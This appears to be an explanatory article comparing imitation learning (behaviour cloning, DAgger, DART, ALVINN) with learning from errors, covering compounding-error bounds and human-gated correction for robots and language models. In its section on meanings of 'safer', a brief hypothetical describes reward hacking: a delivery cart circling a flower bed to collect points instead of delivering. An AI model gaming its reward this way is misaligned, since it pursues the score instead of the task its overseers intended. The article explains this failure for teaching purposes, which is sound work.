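# Imitation learning versus learning from one's own errors, and which makes machines safer

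## What is the difference between copying correct behaviour and learning from errors?

Imitation learning trains a machine by giving it recorded examples of a task done well and adjusting it until it does the same. In learning from errors, the machine attempts the task itself, and information about what it did wrong changes how it acts next time. Engineers use both methods, often in combination, to build robots, self-driving vehicles and the language models behind chatbots. A machine trained only by imitation may have no usable response in situations its examples didn't cover, while a machine that learns from its errors has to make some errors in order to learn. Which method produces safer behaviour depends on the details of the training and on what "safer" means.

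### The basic terms

Suppose a delivery cart must stay on a path through a park, using a front camera and a motor that turns its wheels. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from its observations, in this case a steering angle from a camera image. The policy is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers, and training means changing those numbers.

A demonstration is a recorded example of the task done correctly. Someone steers the cart along the path by remote control while a computer stores each camera image with the angle the person chose at that moment. Behaviour cloning, which is what copying means here, then trains the network to predict the person's angle from each recorded image. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) counts any proficient agent as an expert, so the demonstrator could also be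 a slow but reliable planning program. It adds that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes cloning from another branch of imitation, which infers the goal behind the demonstrations, such as keeping to the middle of the path, and then works out actions that serve it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The cart drives itself while a program awards points, perhaps one for each metre on the path and minus fifty for a wheel on the grass. Training then makes the choices that came before a high score more likely. An error signal is any information indicating that the learner's own behaviour was wrong, such as these points, an expert's correction or a failed test.

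*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the two kinds of training to two ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, where the player learns the result at the end of each game but not which move lost it. Copying is like watching a grandmaster play excellent moves in positions that a novice rarely reaches.

The trouble with the grandmaster's positions is the reason for the terms on-policy and off-policy. On-policy data record behaviour that the learner itself has just produced. Off-policy data record behaviour that someone else produced, or that the learner produced at an earlier stage. For the cart, a recording of the person's drive is off-policy and a recording of the cart's own latest drive is on-policy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to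 No-Regret Online Learning*, write the difference as two quantities to minimise:

$$\text{cloning: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)] \qquad \text{what one wants: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

Here *s* is a situation, π is the cart's policy and π* is the expert's. The term ℓ(*s*, π) measures how far the cart's choice in that situation is from the expert's, and *d* describes which situations come up and how often. The two measures differ only in the subscript, because cloning uses the situations the expert meets, while performance in use depends on the situations the cart meets. A cart can do very well by the first measure and badly by the second, because a small slip takes it to places the expert never visited, where further slips are more likely.

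Language models fit the same scheme. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, treat the request plus the text written so far as the situation, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. In this field, cloning is called supervised fine-tuning. Song and Zheng use "on-policy" strictly, so text written by an older version of the model becomes off-policy as training continues. Rescoring that text doesn't make it on-policy, because the situations in it still come from the older version. They distinguish this from "offline" learning, which uses a fixed collection, whoever produced it.

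### A scale of methods

Several methods lie between pure copying and pure trial and error. For the cart, they run roughly in this order:

1. Clone correct examples only. The person drives well, and the network trains on nothing else.
2. Clone demonstrations that include disturbances and recoveries. In the method of Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, a program perturbs the controls while the expert is demonstrating, so the recording also shows the expert correcting the deviation.
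3. Collect expert corrections in situations that the learner reached. In DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced, the cart drives, the expert gives the right angle for each image along the way, and those pairs join all the earlier ones before the network trains again.
4. Have a teacher model score the learner's own output at every step. For language models this is on-policy distillation, which moves the learner towards the teacher's probabilities for each word.
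5. Reward results. The cart gets its points and nobody tells it what it should have done.
6. Correct the machine at run time and leave the network alone. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey of robot policies that take in images and instructions, describes systems that adjust their behaviour on the spot when a person comments on it.

Some of these methods let the engineer set how much of the training data comes from the learner's own behaviour. DAgger has a setting for how often the expert, instead of the learner, controls the machine while it gathers data. If the expert is always in control, the result is ordinary demonstration. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, which gives the learner full control after the first round, often works best. Song and Zheng describe a similar distillation method for language models, called GKD, in which the engineer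 chooses what fraction of the training text the learner writes.

The names for these methods are as unsettled as the boundaries between them. Thinking Machines describes DAgger as an iterative form of supervised fine-tuning, which puts it with the copying methods. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, a close relative of DAgger, as a form of reinforcement learning in which a teacher supplies the reward. Both descriptions are fair, because a cart trained with DAgger copies the expert's actions, but its own mistakes determine which situations the expert has to label.

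Methods along the scale differ in whose behaviour produces the situations and in how much each signal conveys. Thinking Machines classifies supervised fine-tuning as off-policy with a dense signal, reinforcement learning as on-policy with a sparse one, and on-policy distillation as on-policy with a dense one. Dense signals also vary in how much they convey. In an example from Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, an imitator at a crossroads receives the expert's choice, "turn right", whereas a student in distillation receives the teacher's whole preference, 80% right and 20% left. So if a cart that practised on its own driving beats a cart that only copied, the reason might be the practice or a more informative signal, and a fair comparison has to hold one of them fixed.

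Run-time correction is at the far end because it involves no training. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain that new observations can change a robot's next action during execution, but only training changes the network's parameters. The same event can serve both purposes. If a person grabs the controls and steers the cart off the grass, they correct it at run time, and an engineer can then add the recording to the training data for the network to learn from.

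Working systems tend to combine several of these methods. In *π∗0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained one policy on demonstrations, on the robot's own attempts with a reward, and on recordings of experts taking over during those attempts. On some of its hardest tasks, the full recipe more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved the failure rate. This is good evidence for the combination, but it doesn't show which part was responsible for the improvement. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the recipe to a humanoid robot for shops. A scoring model labels each moment of an attempt as going better or worse than expected, except during human takeovers, which always count as good behaviour. The robot therefore learns from the outcomes of its own actions and copies the human's, using a single training set.

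### Learning from an error and recovering from one

Learning from errors changes the network during training, and any benefit appears on later journeys. Recovery happens within a single journey, as when the cart puts a wheel on the grass and gets back to the path without any change to its network. A machine can learn to recover by imitation, as it can other skills, so it doesn't have to learn this from its own errors.

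The experiments with DART are a clear example. Laskey and colleagues set the size of the disturbance to match the errors they expected the finished policy to make, so the experts had to correct errors of about that size. Four people then taught a Toyota robot to reach for an object in clutter by pushing other things out of the way. Performance was on average 62% higher than with plain cloning. All the training data were off-policy, and the people were correcting disturbances that a program had injected into their control of the robot. On a simulated walking humanoid, the disturbances reduced the expert's score by only 5% during data collection, while DAgger had to run policies that scored 80% below the expert. On a real machine the same gap could mean broken parts or worse, which is why Laskey and colleagues list dangerous situations during training among the drawbacks of on-policy methods.

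*RaC* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to the middle of the scale. A robot first clones ordinary demonstrations, then trains on recordings of a person stepping in to show how to recover and correct. The robot is still imitating, but its own attempts produce the situations in which the person steps in, so *RaC* mixes imitation of recovery with on-policy data.

A machine can also learn from its errors without learning to recover from them. Suppose the cart loses fifty points and its practice run ends as soon as a wheel touches the grass. After enough runs, the cart may leave the path very rarely, but it will never have practised coming back, because every run ended when it left.

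*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* groups recovering from errors and learning from them under one heading, but two of its examples show how they differ. CorrectNav, a navigation system, repeatedly collects its own failed trajectories, generates corrective actions for them and trains on the result. Agentic Robot uses a model that checks whether the robot has completed each step and, if it has not, triggers a recovery routine that the designers wrote beforehand. Both methods may help a robot recover from a failure, but only CorrectNav's makes the same failure less likely in future.

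### Four meanings of "safer"

Gao and colleagues define safety for robots as keeping risks within stated limits during both learning and operation. A method that produces a careful cart only after a hundred collisions has therefore not kept risk low during learning. They list safety separately from robustness, which is the ability to keep performing a task under disturbance. Much of the evidence from robotics concerns task success, and a higher success rate improves safety only where failures hurt someone or break something.

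Researchers test at least four different properties within that broad definition. The simplest is a lower number of harmful acts. For example, the cart hits fewer people, or a chatbot gives fewer dangerous answers. A machine can also be safer because its mistakes do less damage. If two carts leave the path equally often, one that returns within a metre is safer than one that carries on into the pond.

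Another safety property is stopping when unsure. A cart that meets a fallen branch it cannot interpret might halt and call for a person. Gao and colleagues include safe termination and assistance, alongside recovery, among the things a robot needs when execution fails, and they warn that cutting human help to save money can undermine safety. But a cart that stops too readily will not complete its deliveries, and stopping in the middle of a road crossing creates a new hazard.

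The last meaning is the absence of unintended goals. If the cart earns a point for every metre on the path, it can collect more points by repeatedly circling a flower bed than by delivering the parcel. It may hit nobody and recover from every slip, but still be doing the wrong thing. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A more capable learner can make the problem worse because it is better at finding such flaws.

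A method may improve one of these properties and harm another. A cart trained on failures could plausibly learn to recover well but also learn from its scoring rule to circle the flower bed. Anyone who calls a training method "safer" should therefore specify which property was measured.

### ALVINN and the shifted road

The difficulty with copying correct behaviour dates back almost to the first neural networks that drove vehicles. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University, and Osa and colleagues count it among the earliest and best-known successes of imitation learning. Dean Pomerleau trained the original 1988 version, described in *ALVINN*, on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, seen from many positions and angles, rather than on a driver's steering. The correct answer for each picture was the curve that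 would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The network then drove the real van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

Pomerleau wanted to replace the artificial pictures with real ones taken while a person drove, but he wrote that examples of accurate driving would not be enough. The network would also need to learn how to return to the road centre after a mistake. The artificial pictures could show the van anywhere on the road, whereas a competent human driver stays in the middle and so provides few examples of returning to it.

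Three years later, Pomerleau had a solution. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), he reported that ALVINN could now learn from a human driver in under five minutes and drive at up to 20 miles per hour. For each camera image, software produced 14 more, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, as if the van had been up to 1.75 metres out of place. The software moved nearby parts of the scene further than distant ones to keep the perspective right, and adjusted the driver's steering angle to match. The network therefore trained on views from an off-centre van, each paired with the steering that would bring it back, although the driver had never left the middle of the road.

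Pomerleau kept a pool of 200 training images and replaced 15 of them every cycle. He chose ten because the network already handled them best, so that images from a long straight stretch would not crowd out those of bends. He picked the other five at random, to keep the pool from filling up with moments when the human driver had briefly steered wrongly.

Pomerleau's method belongs beside DART on the scale of methods, because it is off-policy cloning with recoveries included and the errors were generated by software. Pomerleau argued that the shifted images were necessary but reported no run without them. Sideways shifts also don't cover every error a van can make, such as pointing in the wrong direction. The technique was possible because its designer could foresee the likely mistake and calculate the remedy. Geometry gives the right steering for a van that is a metre off-centre, but no comparable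 formula exists for a language model halfway through a wrong answer.

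## Why do small mistakes grow when a machine has seen only correct behaviour?

Pomerleau's shifted images dealt with a mistake he could foresee. Nearly twenty years later, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) described the general problem and put a limit on how bad it can get. Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits. Over a task of T steps, its extra cost compared with the expert's can reach the order of T²ε, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the extra cost. Researchers call this growth compounding error.

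In 2011, Ross and colleagues presented a remedy called DAgger, which trains the learner on situations that it reached itself. The mathematical case for letting a machine make mistakes in training began with the two papers. Lecturers still teach the quadratic argument much as it stood then, as in the University of Washington's *Imitation Learning* slides, but later theory has qualified it.

### The argument for quadratic growth

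The delivery cart makes T steering decisions on its way through the park. Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 0 on the path and 1 off it, and J(π) is policy π's average total penalty over the drive. We assume that the expert always steers the same way in the same situation. We also assume that training went well, meaning that on new recordings of the expert's drives, the policy disagrees with the expert in only a small fraction ε of the steps.

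Now the cart drives itself. It starts where the expert would start, and its journey is identical to the expert's until their first disagreement, a fact that *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) also relies on. So the chance that the first disagreement happens at a particular step is no higher than the policy's error rate on the expert's recordings of that step. The error rates of all T steps add up to Tε, so the chance that the cart has gone wrong by any given step is at most Tε.

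For everything after the first mistake, the argument assumes the worst. Each remaining step may cost the full 1 where the expert would have paid nothing. The extra cost at step *t* is then at most the chance that a mistake has already happened, and adding up the steps gives the bound:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(\text{a mistake by step }t)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}T\varepsilon\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

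One factor of T counts the chances to make a first mistake. The other counts the steps that a single mistake can spoil.

The pessimism about later steps arises because ε measures error only in situations the expert encounters. If the expert never puts a wheel on the grass, the policy could steer wrongly on every picture taken from there without changing ε. The network will still produce a steering angle on the grass, but nobody has checked it. Collecting more recordings of the same good driving doesn't help. Goel and colleagues, who study machines that move to a changed environment, point out that even unlimited demonstrations cannot determine what the expert would do in situations that never appear in them.

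Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems produce costs this large. In an example from the 2010 paper, the learner's cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. This learner makes all its errors on the first decision, where it goes wrong with probability εT and then incurs a cost at all T steps. They also cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence using its own previous output as its next input. A wrong output leads to further wrong outputs until a second error cancels the first. With ε = 0.001, the formula for that example gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000.

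The T²ε bound is tight, but it describes what a given error rate can lead to, not how badly a cloned policy will do after a given number of demonstrations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) pointed out that the 2010 example concerns a particular policy with error rate ε that cloning would never produce, because cloning solves the example perfectly given one demonstration. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can avoid quadratic growth under certain conditions.

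### The cart in numbers

Suppose the cart slips off the path with probability 0.001 at each step, and that once off it never finds its way back. The chance that it has not slipped in its first *t* steps is 0.999 multiplied by itself *t* times, so the chance that it is off the path at step *t* is 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Adding these chances gives the average number of steps off the path:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right)\approx 4.9\qquad\qquad\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right)\approx 368$$

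A second cart slips just as often but returns to the path within 5 steps. Over 100 steps it slips 0.1 times on average, so it spends an average of at most about 0.5 steps off the path.

| Steps in the journey | Steps off the path, cart never returns | Steps off the path, cart returns within 5 steps | Worst case, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 5 | 1,000 |

Making the journey ten times longer multiplies the second cart's total by ten and the first cart's by about 75. The first cart's factor would be close to 100 if slips were rarer, but on the long journey it has usually slipped well before the end, and once it is lost, further slips make no difference. The two carts are equally accurate on the path, so they would score the same on a test that used the expert's recordings.

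The outcomes behind the average of 4.9 are also uneven. The first cart never leaves the path in about nine short journeys out of ten, but in the remaining one it spends roughly half the journey on the grass.

How fast the damage grows also depends on what counts as damage. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapted the 2010 proof to tasks that either succeed or fail, where a mistake is penalised once, at the end, instead of at every later step. This lowers the bound to the order of Tε. The first cart has a 9.5% chance of leaving the path within 100 steps and a 63% chance within 1,000. Quadratic growth therefore applies to harm that keeps building up, such as a lost cart obstructing a cycle lane, but not to a single crash that ends the journey.

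Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, recommends reading T as the length of time over which one mistake can have effects, which may be much shorter than the task. For the second cart, T is 5 steps, however large the park is. Robot designers sometimes try to shrink T directly. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the common practice of having a policy issue a block of several actions each time it observes the scene, partly because fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound. However, the robot then carries out each block without observing the scene again.

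### How one error leads to the next

The bound allows for the worst after a first mistake, but it doesn't explain why things would go badly in practice. One reason is that the machine meets unfamiliar pictures. Another is that its past actions often feed into its next decision. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns from recordings of people stopping at a yellow light. A driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always still braking at the next, so the policy can predict the driver very well by repeating the last action. Its error rate looks excellent on the recordings, where the last action was always the driver's. But on the road the policy repeats the car's own last action, so one mistaken touch of the brake leads to another and the car keeps braking. The paper lists several self-driving projects that ran into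 this kind of latching.

Ross and colleagues found a similar problem in the video game *Super Mario Bros.* Their expert was a planning program with full access to the game's state, and it always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle because no demonstration contained that position, and adding more demonstrations made no difference.

Measurements on recent robot policies suggest that small errors often grow, though not always. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) introduced small action errors from individual starting states and tracked what happened to them. The error clearly died away in few states, and it often grew in those where the growth rate could be determined. Over longer periods the growth levelled off, but this did not mean that the error had been corrected. The study concludes that designers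 should not rely on standard imitation to produce recovery, and should train for it explicitly if they want it.

### DAgger

One remedy in Ross and Bagnell's 2010 work trains a separate policy for every step. The policy for step 1 learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then drives the first step, the expert takes over, and the recording trains a policy for step 2, and so on. Each policy learns from the kind of situation it will face, including those that earlier errors cause. But a journey of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, trained one after another.

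DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, gets a similar effect with a single policy:

1. Record the expert driving, and clone a first policy from the recordings.
2. Let the current policy drive, and store every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

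If the cart drifts towards the pond in round three, the training data for round four include pictures taken as the cart approached the pond, each labelled with the expert's steering. The engineer also keeps the data from earlier rounds, which stops the policy from losing what it had already learned. After a set number of rounds, the engineer tests the policies from every round and keeps the best.

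The main experiment by Ross and colleagues used *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Five times a second, a simple linear formula turned a shrunken screen image into a steering angle. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The DAgger policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. The cloned policy fell three or four times a lap, according to Bagnell, and adding more demonstrations did not change that because good laps look much alike.

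This comparison isolates the effect of whose driving produced the images unusually well. Both policies learned from the same type of signal, a human's steering angle, and Bagnell gives the result for equal numbers of examples. But the learner is very small, and falling off the track does no harm in this game because the software puts the kart back in the middle.

Bagnell reports a harder test in which a drone learned to fly through a dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. In many of its remaining crashes, the drone dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit the same tree sideways while avoiding another. The expert's corrections could not fix this because they depended on a tree that was out of the drone's view, and the drone had no memory.

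### Recoverability

DAgger's guarantee depends on recoverability, *u*. Suppose the cart makes one wrong choice and the expert takes over straight afterwards. Recoverability is the largest number of extra steps off the path that such a mistake can cause, compared with the expert having driven throughout. If the expert always needs at most 5 steps to get back to the path, *u* is 5. Despite the name, a low *u* means that recovery is easy.

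The proof swaps drivers one step at a time. Picture a series of journeys. In the first, the expert drives all the way. In the next, the learner drives one step and the expert does the rest, then the learner drives two steps, and so on until it drives all T. Neighbouring journeys differ in who makes a single decision. If the learner and the expert agree on that decision, the costs are equal, and if they disagree, the costs differ by at most *u*. Write Jₖ for the average cost of the journey in which the learner drives the first *k* steps. Adding the T differences gives

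$$J_T-J_0\;=\;\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left(J_k-J_{k-1}\right)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{T}u\,\varepsilon'_k\;=\;u\,T\,\varepsilon'$$

The left-hand side is the learner's extra cost over the expert's. ε′ₖ is the chance that the learner and the expert disagree at step *k* after the learner has driven all the earlier steps, and ε′ is the average of these chances over the journey.

The error rate ε′ in this bound therefore differs from the ε in the cloning bound. It measures how often the policy disagrees with the expert in the situations that the *learner* reaches. For a cloned policy, ε′ may be far higher than ε, and DAgger is designed to reduce it. With *u* = 5, T = 100 and ε′ = 0.001, the bound is 0.5 steps off the path, the same as for the cart that returned quickly. If the policy disagrees with the expert in a tenth of the situations it reaches, the bound rises to 50.

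DAgger isn't guaranteed to succeed. Ross and colleagues prove that one of the policies from the successive rounds will do about as well in the situations it encounters as the best single policy could have done on all the combined data. Bagnell says that either the combined data become too hard for the learner to fit, or some policy in the series drives well. The proof also requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to *uT*, and it assumes a well-behaved training objective, which neural networks don't generally have. In practice, DAgger has needed far fewer rounds than the theory requires. The kart needed 15 rounds for laps of about 1,000 decisions.

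The gain over cloning disappears when one mistake is fatal. Suppose the cart rolls into the pond on its second step. Even if the expert takes over immediately, every remaining step costs 1. Then *u* is about as large as T, and *uTε′* becomes T²ε′, the same quadratic form as the bound for cloning. Foster and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their own version of the formula. Irreversible mistakes therefore need some other protection. An engineer may do more for safety by putting a fence round the pond, which lowers *u* without any training.

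Textbook summaries tend to leave out this condition and state only that DAgger turns quadratic growth into linear growth. That is correct if the cost is the number of times the learner disagrees with the expert. A single disagreement then adds 1 to the cost, whatever follows from it, so *u* is never more than 1. Spencer and colleagues say in a footnote that this is the cost they usually have in mind. But a linear bound on disagreements doesn't give a linear bound on harm, because a cart at the bottom of the pond could agree with the expert on every later decision, and its count of disagreements would stay at one.

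Bagnell describes a variant that takes harm into account. It estimates how bad the outcome of each possible action would be if the expert had to recover from it, rather than recording only the expert's preferred action. A learner trained this way can treat a turn into the water as a different kind of error from a slightly wide turn. The variant needs considerably more computation and data.

Experiments give some support to the idea that recoverability is what matters. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) trained policies to imitate experts in tasks of varying length where the learner sees only part of the situation. Cloning's shortfall per step rose strongly as tasks got longer, which is a sign that mistakes were compounding. DAgger's rose less, probably because the learner could recover from its mistakes in these tasks. The study also suggests that cloning struggled mainly because its policies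 could not represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and less because it had too few demonstrations.

### The practical costs, and human takeovers

DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in any situation the learner reaches, at any time during training. The lecture slides *Interactive IL* call this the key assumption. A planning program in a video game can do this easily. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why people find it tiring and surprisingly difficult. When the learner has full control, the human expert turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. People steer by feeling how the vehicle responds, so their steering gets worse without that response.

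Sharing control doesn't solve the problem. In DAgger's mixed version, the car follows either the person or the learner at each step, chosen at random with weighted odds. This feels to the person like a delay in the controls, and people respond to delay by over-correcting. Kelly and colleagues compare this over-correction to the oscillations pilots can cause when trying to steady an aircraft. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) also names constant switching as an obstacle to good corrections.

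Language models avoid this difficulty because the expert can be another model, which, unlike a human driver, does not need to feel the wheel to choose the right action. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) queries a teacher model for the right action in each situation the student model meets.

The other drawback is that a half-trained learner has to be in control while it makes its mistakes. Giving the expert more control makes training safer, but it also makes the data more like ordinary demonstrations. Kelly and colleagues doubt that a satisfactory setting always exists, and finding one on a real car means testing risky ones too.

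In their alternative, human-gated DAgger, the learner drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes over completely, steers back to safety and returns control. The system records training data only while the person is driving, adds them to the earlier data and retrains the policy after each round. This makes labelling much easier, since the person simply drives and feels the car respond. The data consist largely of recoveries from trouble that the learner got into by itself.

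Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars. All the policies started as the same clone, trained on 10,000 expert actions, and then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, human-gated training learned faster and more steadily than either cloning or DAgger. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the learner held control more often, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human's answers had got worse. In the last round of human-gated training, the expert supplied fewer corrections than planned because the car rarely needed any.

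Kelly and colleagues also trained and tested policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver ready throughout. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the human-gated policy did neither. Each policy drove only about a kilometre, and they treat the result as a reason for further trials, not as proof.

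DAgger's guarantee assumes that an expert gives an answer for every situation the learner visits. Human gating doesn't meet that assumption, because the learner gets no correction for clumsy driving that the person lets pass. The person also has to watch all the time. In robot-gated methods the machine asks for help when it is unsure, which takes less of the person's attention, but Gao and colleagues note that such methods are only as good as the estimates that trigger the request. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the person's corrections with the policy's own actions instead of handing over control.

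Having a human expert take over does less to reduce the danger of letting the learner make mistakes. The expert steps in only after the car is in an unsafe situation, and has to correct it in time. Kelly and colleagues rule out their method wherever an expert cannot recognise danger and react to it quickly.

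## When are correct examples enough?

DAgger and its relatives let a half-trained machine make mistakes, which is justified only if good demonstrations aren't enough on their own. Theorists have since found several conditions under which they are enough. One proof shows that the length of a task need not affect how well a cloned policy performs, another that the damage grows with the square of the length, and a third that it can grow exponentially. These results are compatible because the proofs make different assumptions about the policies a learner can choose from and about how a machine responds to small deviations.

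### Longer tasks also supply more examples

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step, ε, as given. Foster and colleagues calculate how small ε becomes after training on *n* demonstrations of T steps each. A thousand drives contain 100,000 pairs of image and steering angle if each drive has 100 steps, and a million if each has 1,000. If the cart uses one rule throughout the journey, all of those pairs are examples of the same rule, and ε falls roughly in proportion to 1/(nT). The chance of going wrong anywhere on the journey is at most Tε, so it is on the order of 1/n however long the journey is.

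A simple version of the proof treats a whole journey as one example. Suppose training picks a policy from a list of M candidates. The expert's own rule is on the list, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Training keeps a candidate that agrees with the expert at every step of all *n* recordings. Now take a bad candidate, one that would depart from the expert somewhere on more than a fraction *q* of journeys. It passes one recording with probability below 1 − *q*, and all *n* with probability below (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). The list holds at most M bad candidates, so the chance that any of them passes is at most M·e^(−qn). Setting that chance to a small number δ gives the bound, where R is the largest total penalty a journey can incur:

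$$q=\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}\qquad\qquad J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;R\,q\;=\;\frac{R\,\ln(M/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, *q* is about 0.018. The cart departs from the expert on fewer than 2% of journeys, whether they last 100 steps or 10,000. If leaving the path carries a penalty of 1 per journey, the extra penalty is at most 0.018. If every step off the path carries a penalty of 1, R equals T, and the bound is 1.8 steps for a journey of 100 steps and 18 for a journey of 1,000. The bound grows linearly with the length of the journey; under the classical theory, only learners that practise were guaranteed linear growth.

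Neural networks don't come as a list, and they usually give probabilities instead of a single action. Foster and colleagues cover them by analysing cloning with the logarithmic loss. The loss at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. The losses over a journey add up to −log of the probability the policy gives to the expert's entire sequence of actions, so training scores whole journeys, as the proof requires. Language models already train on this loss. In experiments that included a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policies did not get worse as the task got longer.

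The guarantee holds only if the policy class, meaning all the policies the network can represent, includes the expert's policy. Theorists call such a class well specified. The same rule must also apply at every step, and the total penalty must stay bounded. If the penalty grows with T, the result again depends on T through R.

Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction with the expert cannot improve the worst case without further assumptions. For example, suppose a fallen branch blocks the start of the cart's path on one day in a thousand, and ordinary driving doesn't reveal which side the expert would pass it on. After 1,000 daily practice drives, there is a 37% chance that no branch has ever appeared. That chance is the same whether the expert drove or the cart drove under correction, because neither affects when branches fall. Serious hazards are often this rare, so practice on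 ordinary days cannot replace deliberately exposing the learner to them.

### Where the quadratic cost remains

Four years earlier, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* had proved something less encouraging. It considers tasks with a finite number of situations, |S|, and no assumption that what is right in one situation says anything about another. For any learner, some task of this kind produces an extra cost of at least the order of

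$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{n}$$

Cloning a consistent expert achieves this rate, so no other method can do fundamentally better across all such tasks. An engineer who doubled the length of the task would need four times as many demonstrations to keep the learner's total shortfall from the expert's performance the same. The limit also applies to a learner that acts for *n* episodes and asks the expert what to do along the way, so DAgger cannot beat cloning in the worst case. The learner still doesn't know what the expert would do, or where each action leads, in situations that never came up during those episodes.

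The two results agree once you account for the policy class. The pessimistic theorem allows a different rule at each step, so a recording of step 40 gives no information about step 41. If each step has M₁ possible rules, the whole journey has M₁ᵀ possible combinations, and the logarithm in Foster and colleagues' bound becomes T times as large. If R also equals T, the bound grows as T². Entering a long memorised code is closer to this unfavourable case, while following a path is closer to the favourable one because steering back to the middle works the same way everywhere.

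The worst case arises in tasks where one wrong choice can ruin the rest of the episode, so it does not contradict DAgger's better bound for recoverable mistakes.

A learner that knows how the world responds to its actions can do better without asking the expert anything. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives a method for this case, MIMIC-MD, which copies the expert in recorded situations and elsewhere chooses actions that bring its overall pattern of visited situations close to the expert's. Up to a constant factor, its performance falls short of the expert's by at most the smaller of T√(|S|/n) and |S|T^1.5/n. For 100 situations (|S|), 100 steps (T) and a million demonstrations (n), ignoring constants, the limit falls from 1 to 0.1. An accurate simulator could supply the knowledge of how the world responds, and any crashes would happen in simulation.

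### Why steering is harder to copy than words

A language model can choose exactly the same word as its expert, but a steering angle lies on a continuous scale, where an exact match almost never happens. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that, from *n* examples of a function that changes gradually between 0 and 1, a learner can predict the function's values to within about 1/n and still have zero chance of getting a new value exactly right. If ε counts every departure from the expert, however small, it equals 1 in this case, and bounds that rely on exact agreement give no guarantee.

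It then matters whether small deviations fade or grow. Simchowitz and colleagues study machines that control theorists call stable, meaning that the effect of a nudge dies away exponentially, both when nobody steers and when the expert does. Even so, on some of these machines, a small error on the expert's recordings becomes larger in use by a factor of at least the order of 1.05^T after T steps, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

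The proof uses two machines whose demonstrations look identical. Let *x* be a cart's sideways deviation from the expert's line. The recordings contain no such deviations, so they don't reveal how the expert would correct one. A policy that copies the expert along the line still has to respond to *x* somehow, with a correction of *a* times *x*. In one version of the construction, each step then changes the deviation as follows:

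$$\text{cart A: } x\to(1.2+a)\,x\qquad\qquad\text{cart B: } x\to(-0.95+a)\,x$$

The expert uses *a* = −1.2 on cart A and *a* = 0.95 on cart B, which removes the deviation in one step. The learner doesn't know which cart it is driving, and its best compromise, *a* = −0.125, makes the deviation grow by 7.5% per step on either cart. A slip of one millimetre becomes about 1.4 metres after 100 steps. Both carts would settle down if left alone, but a policy that does nothing isn't copying the expert. On cart A, copying the expert's ordinary steering cancels the effect that had kept the cart stable.

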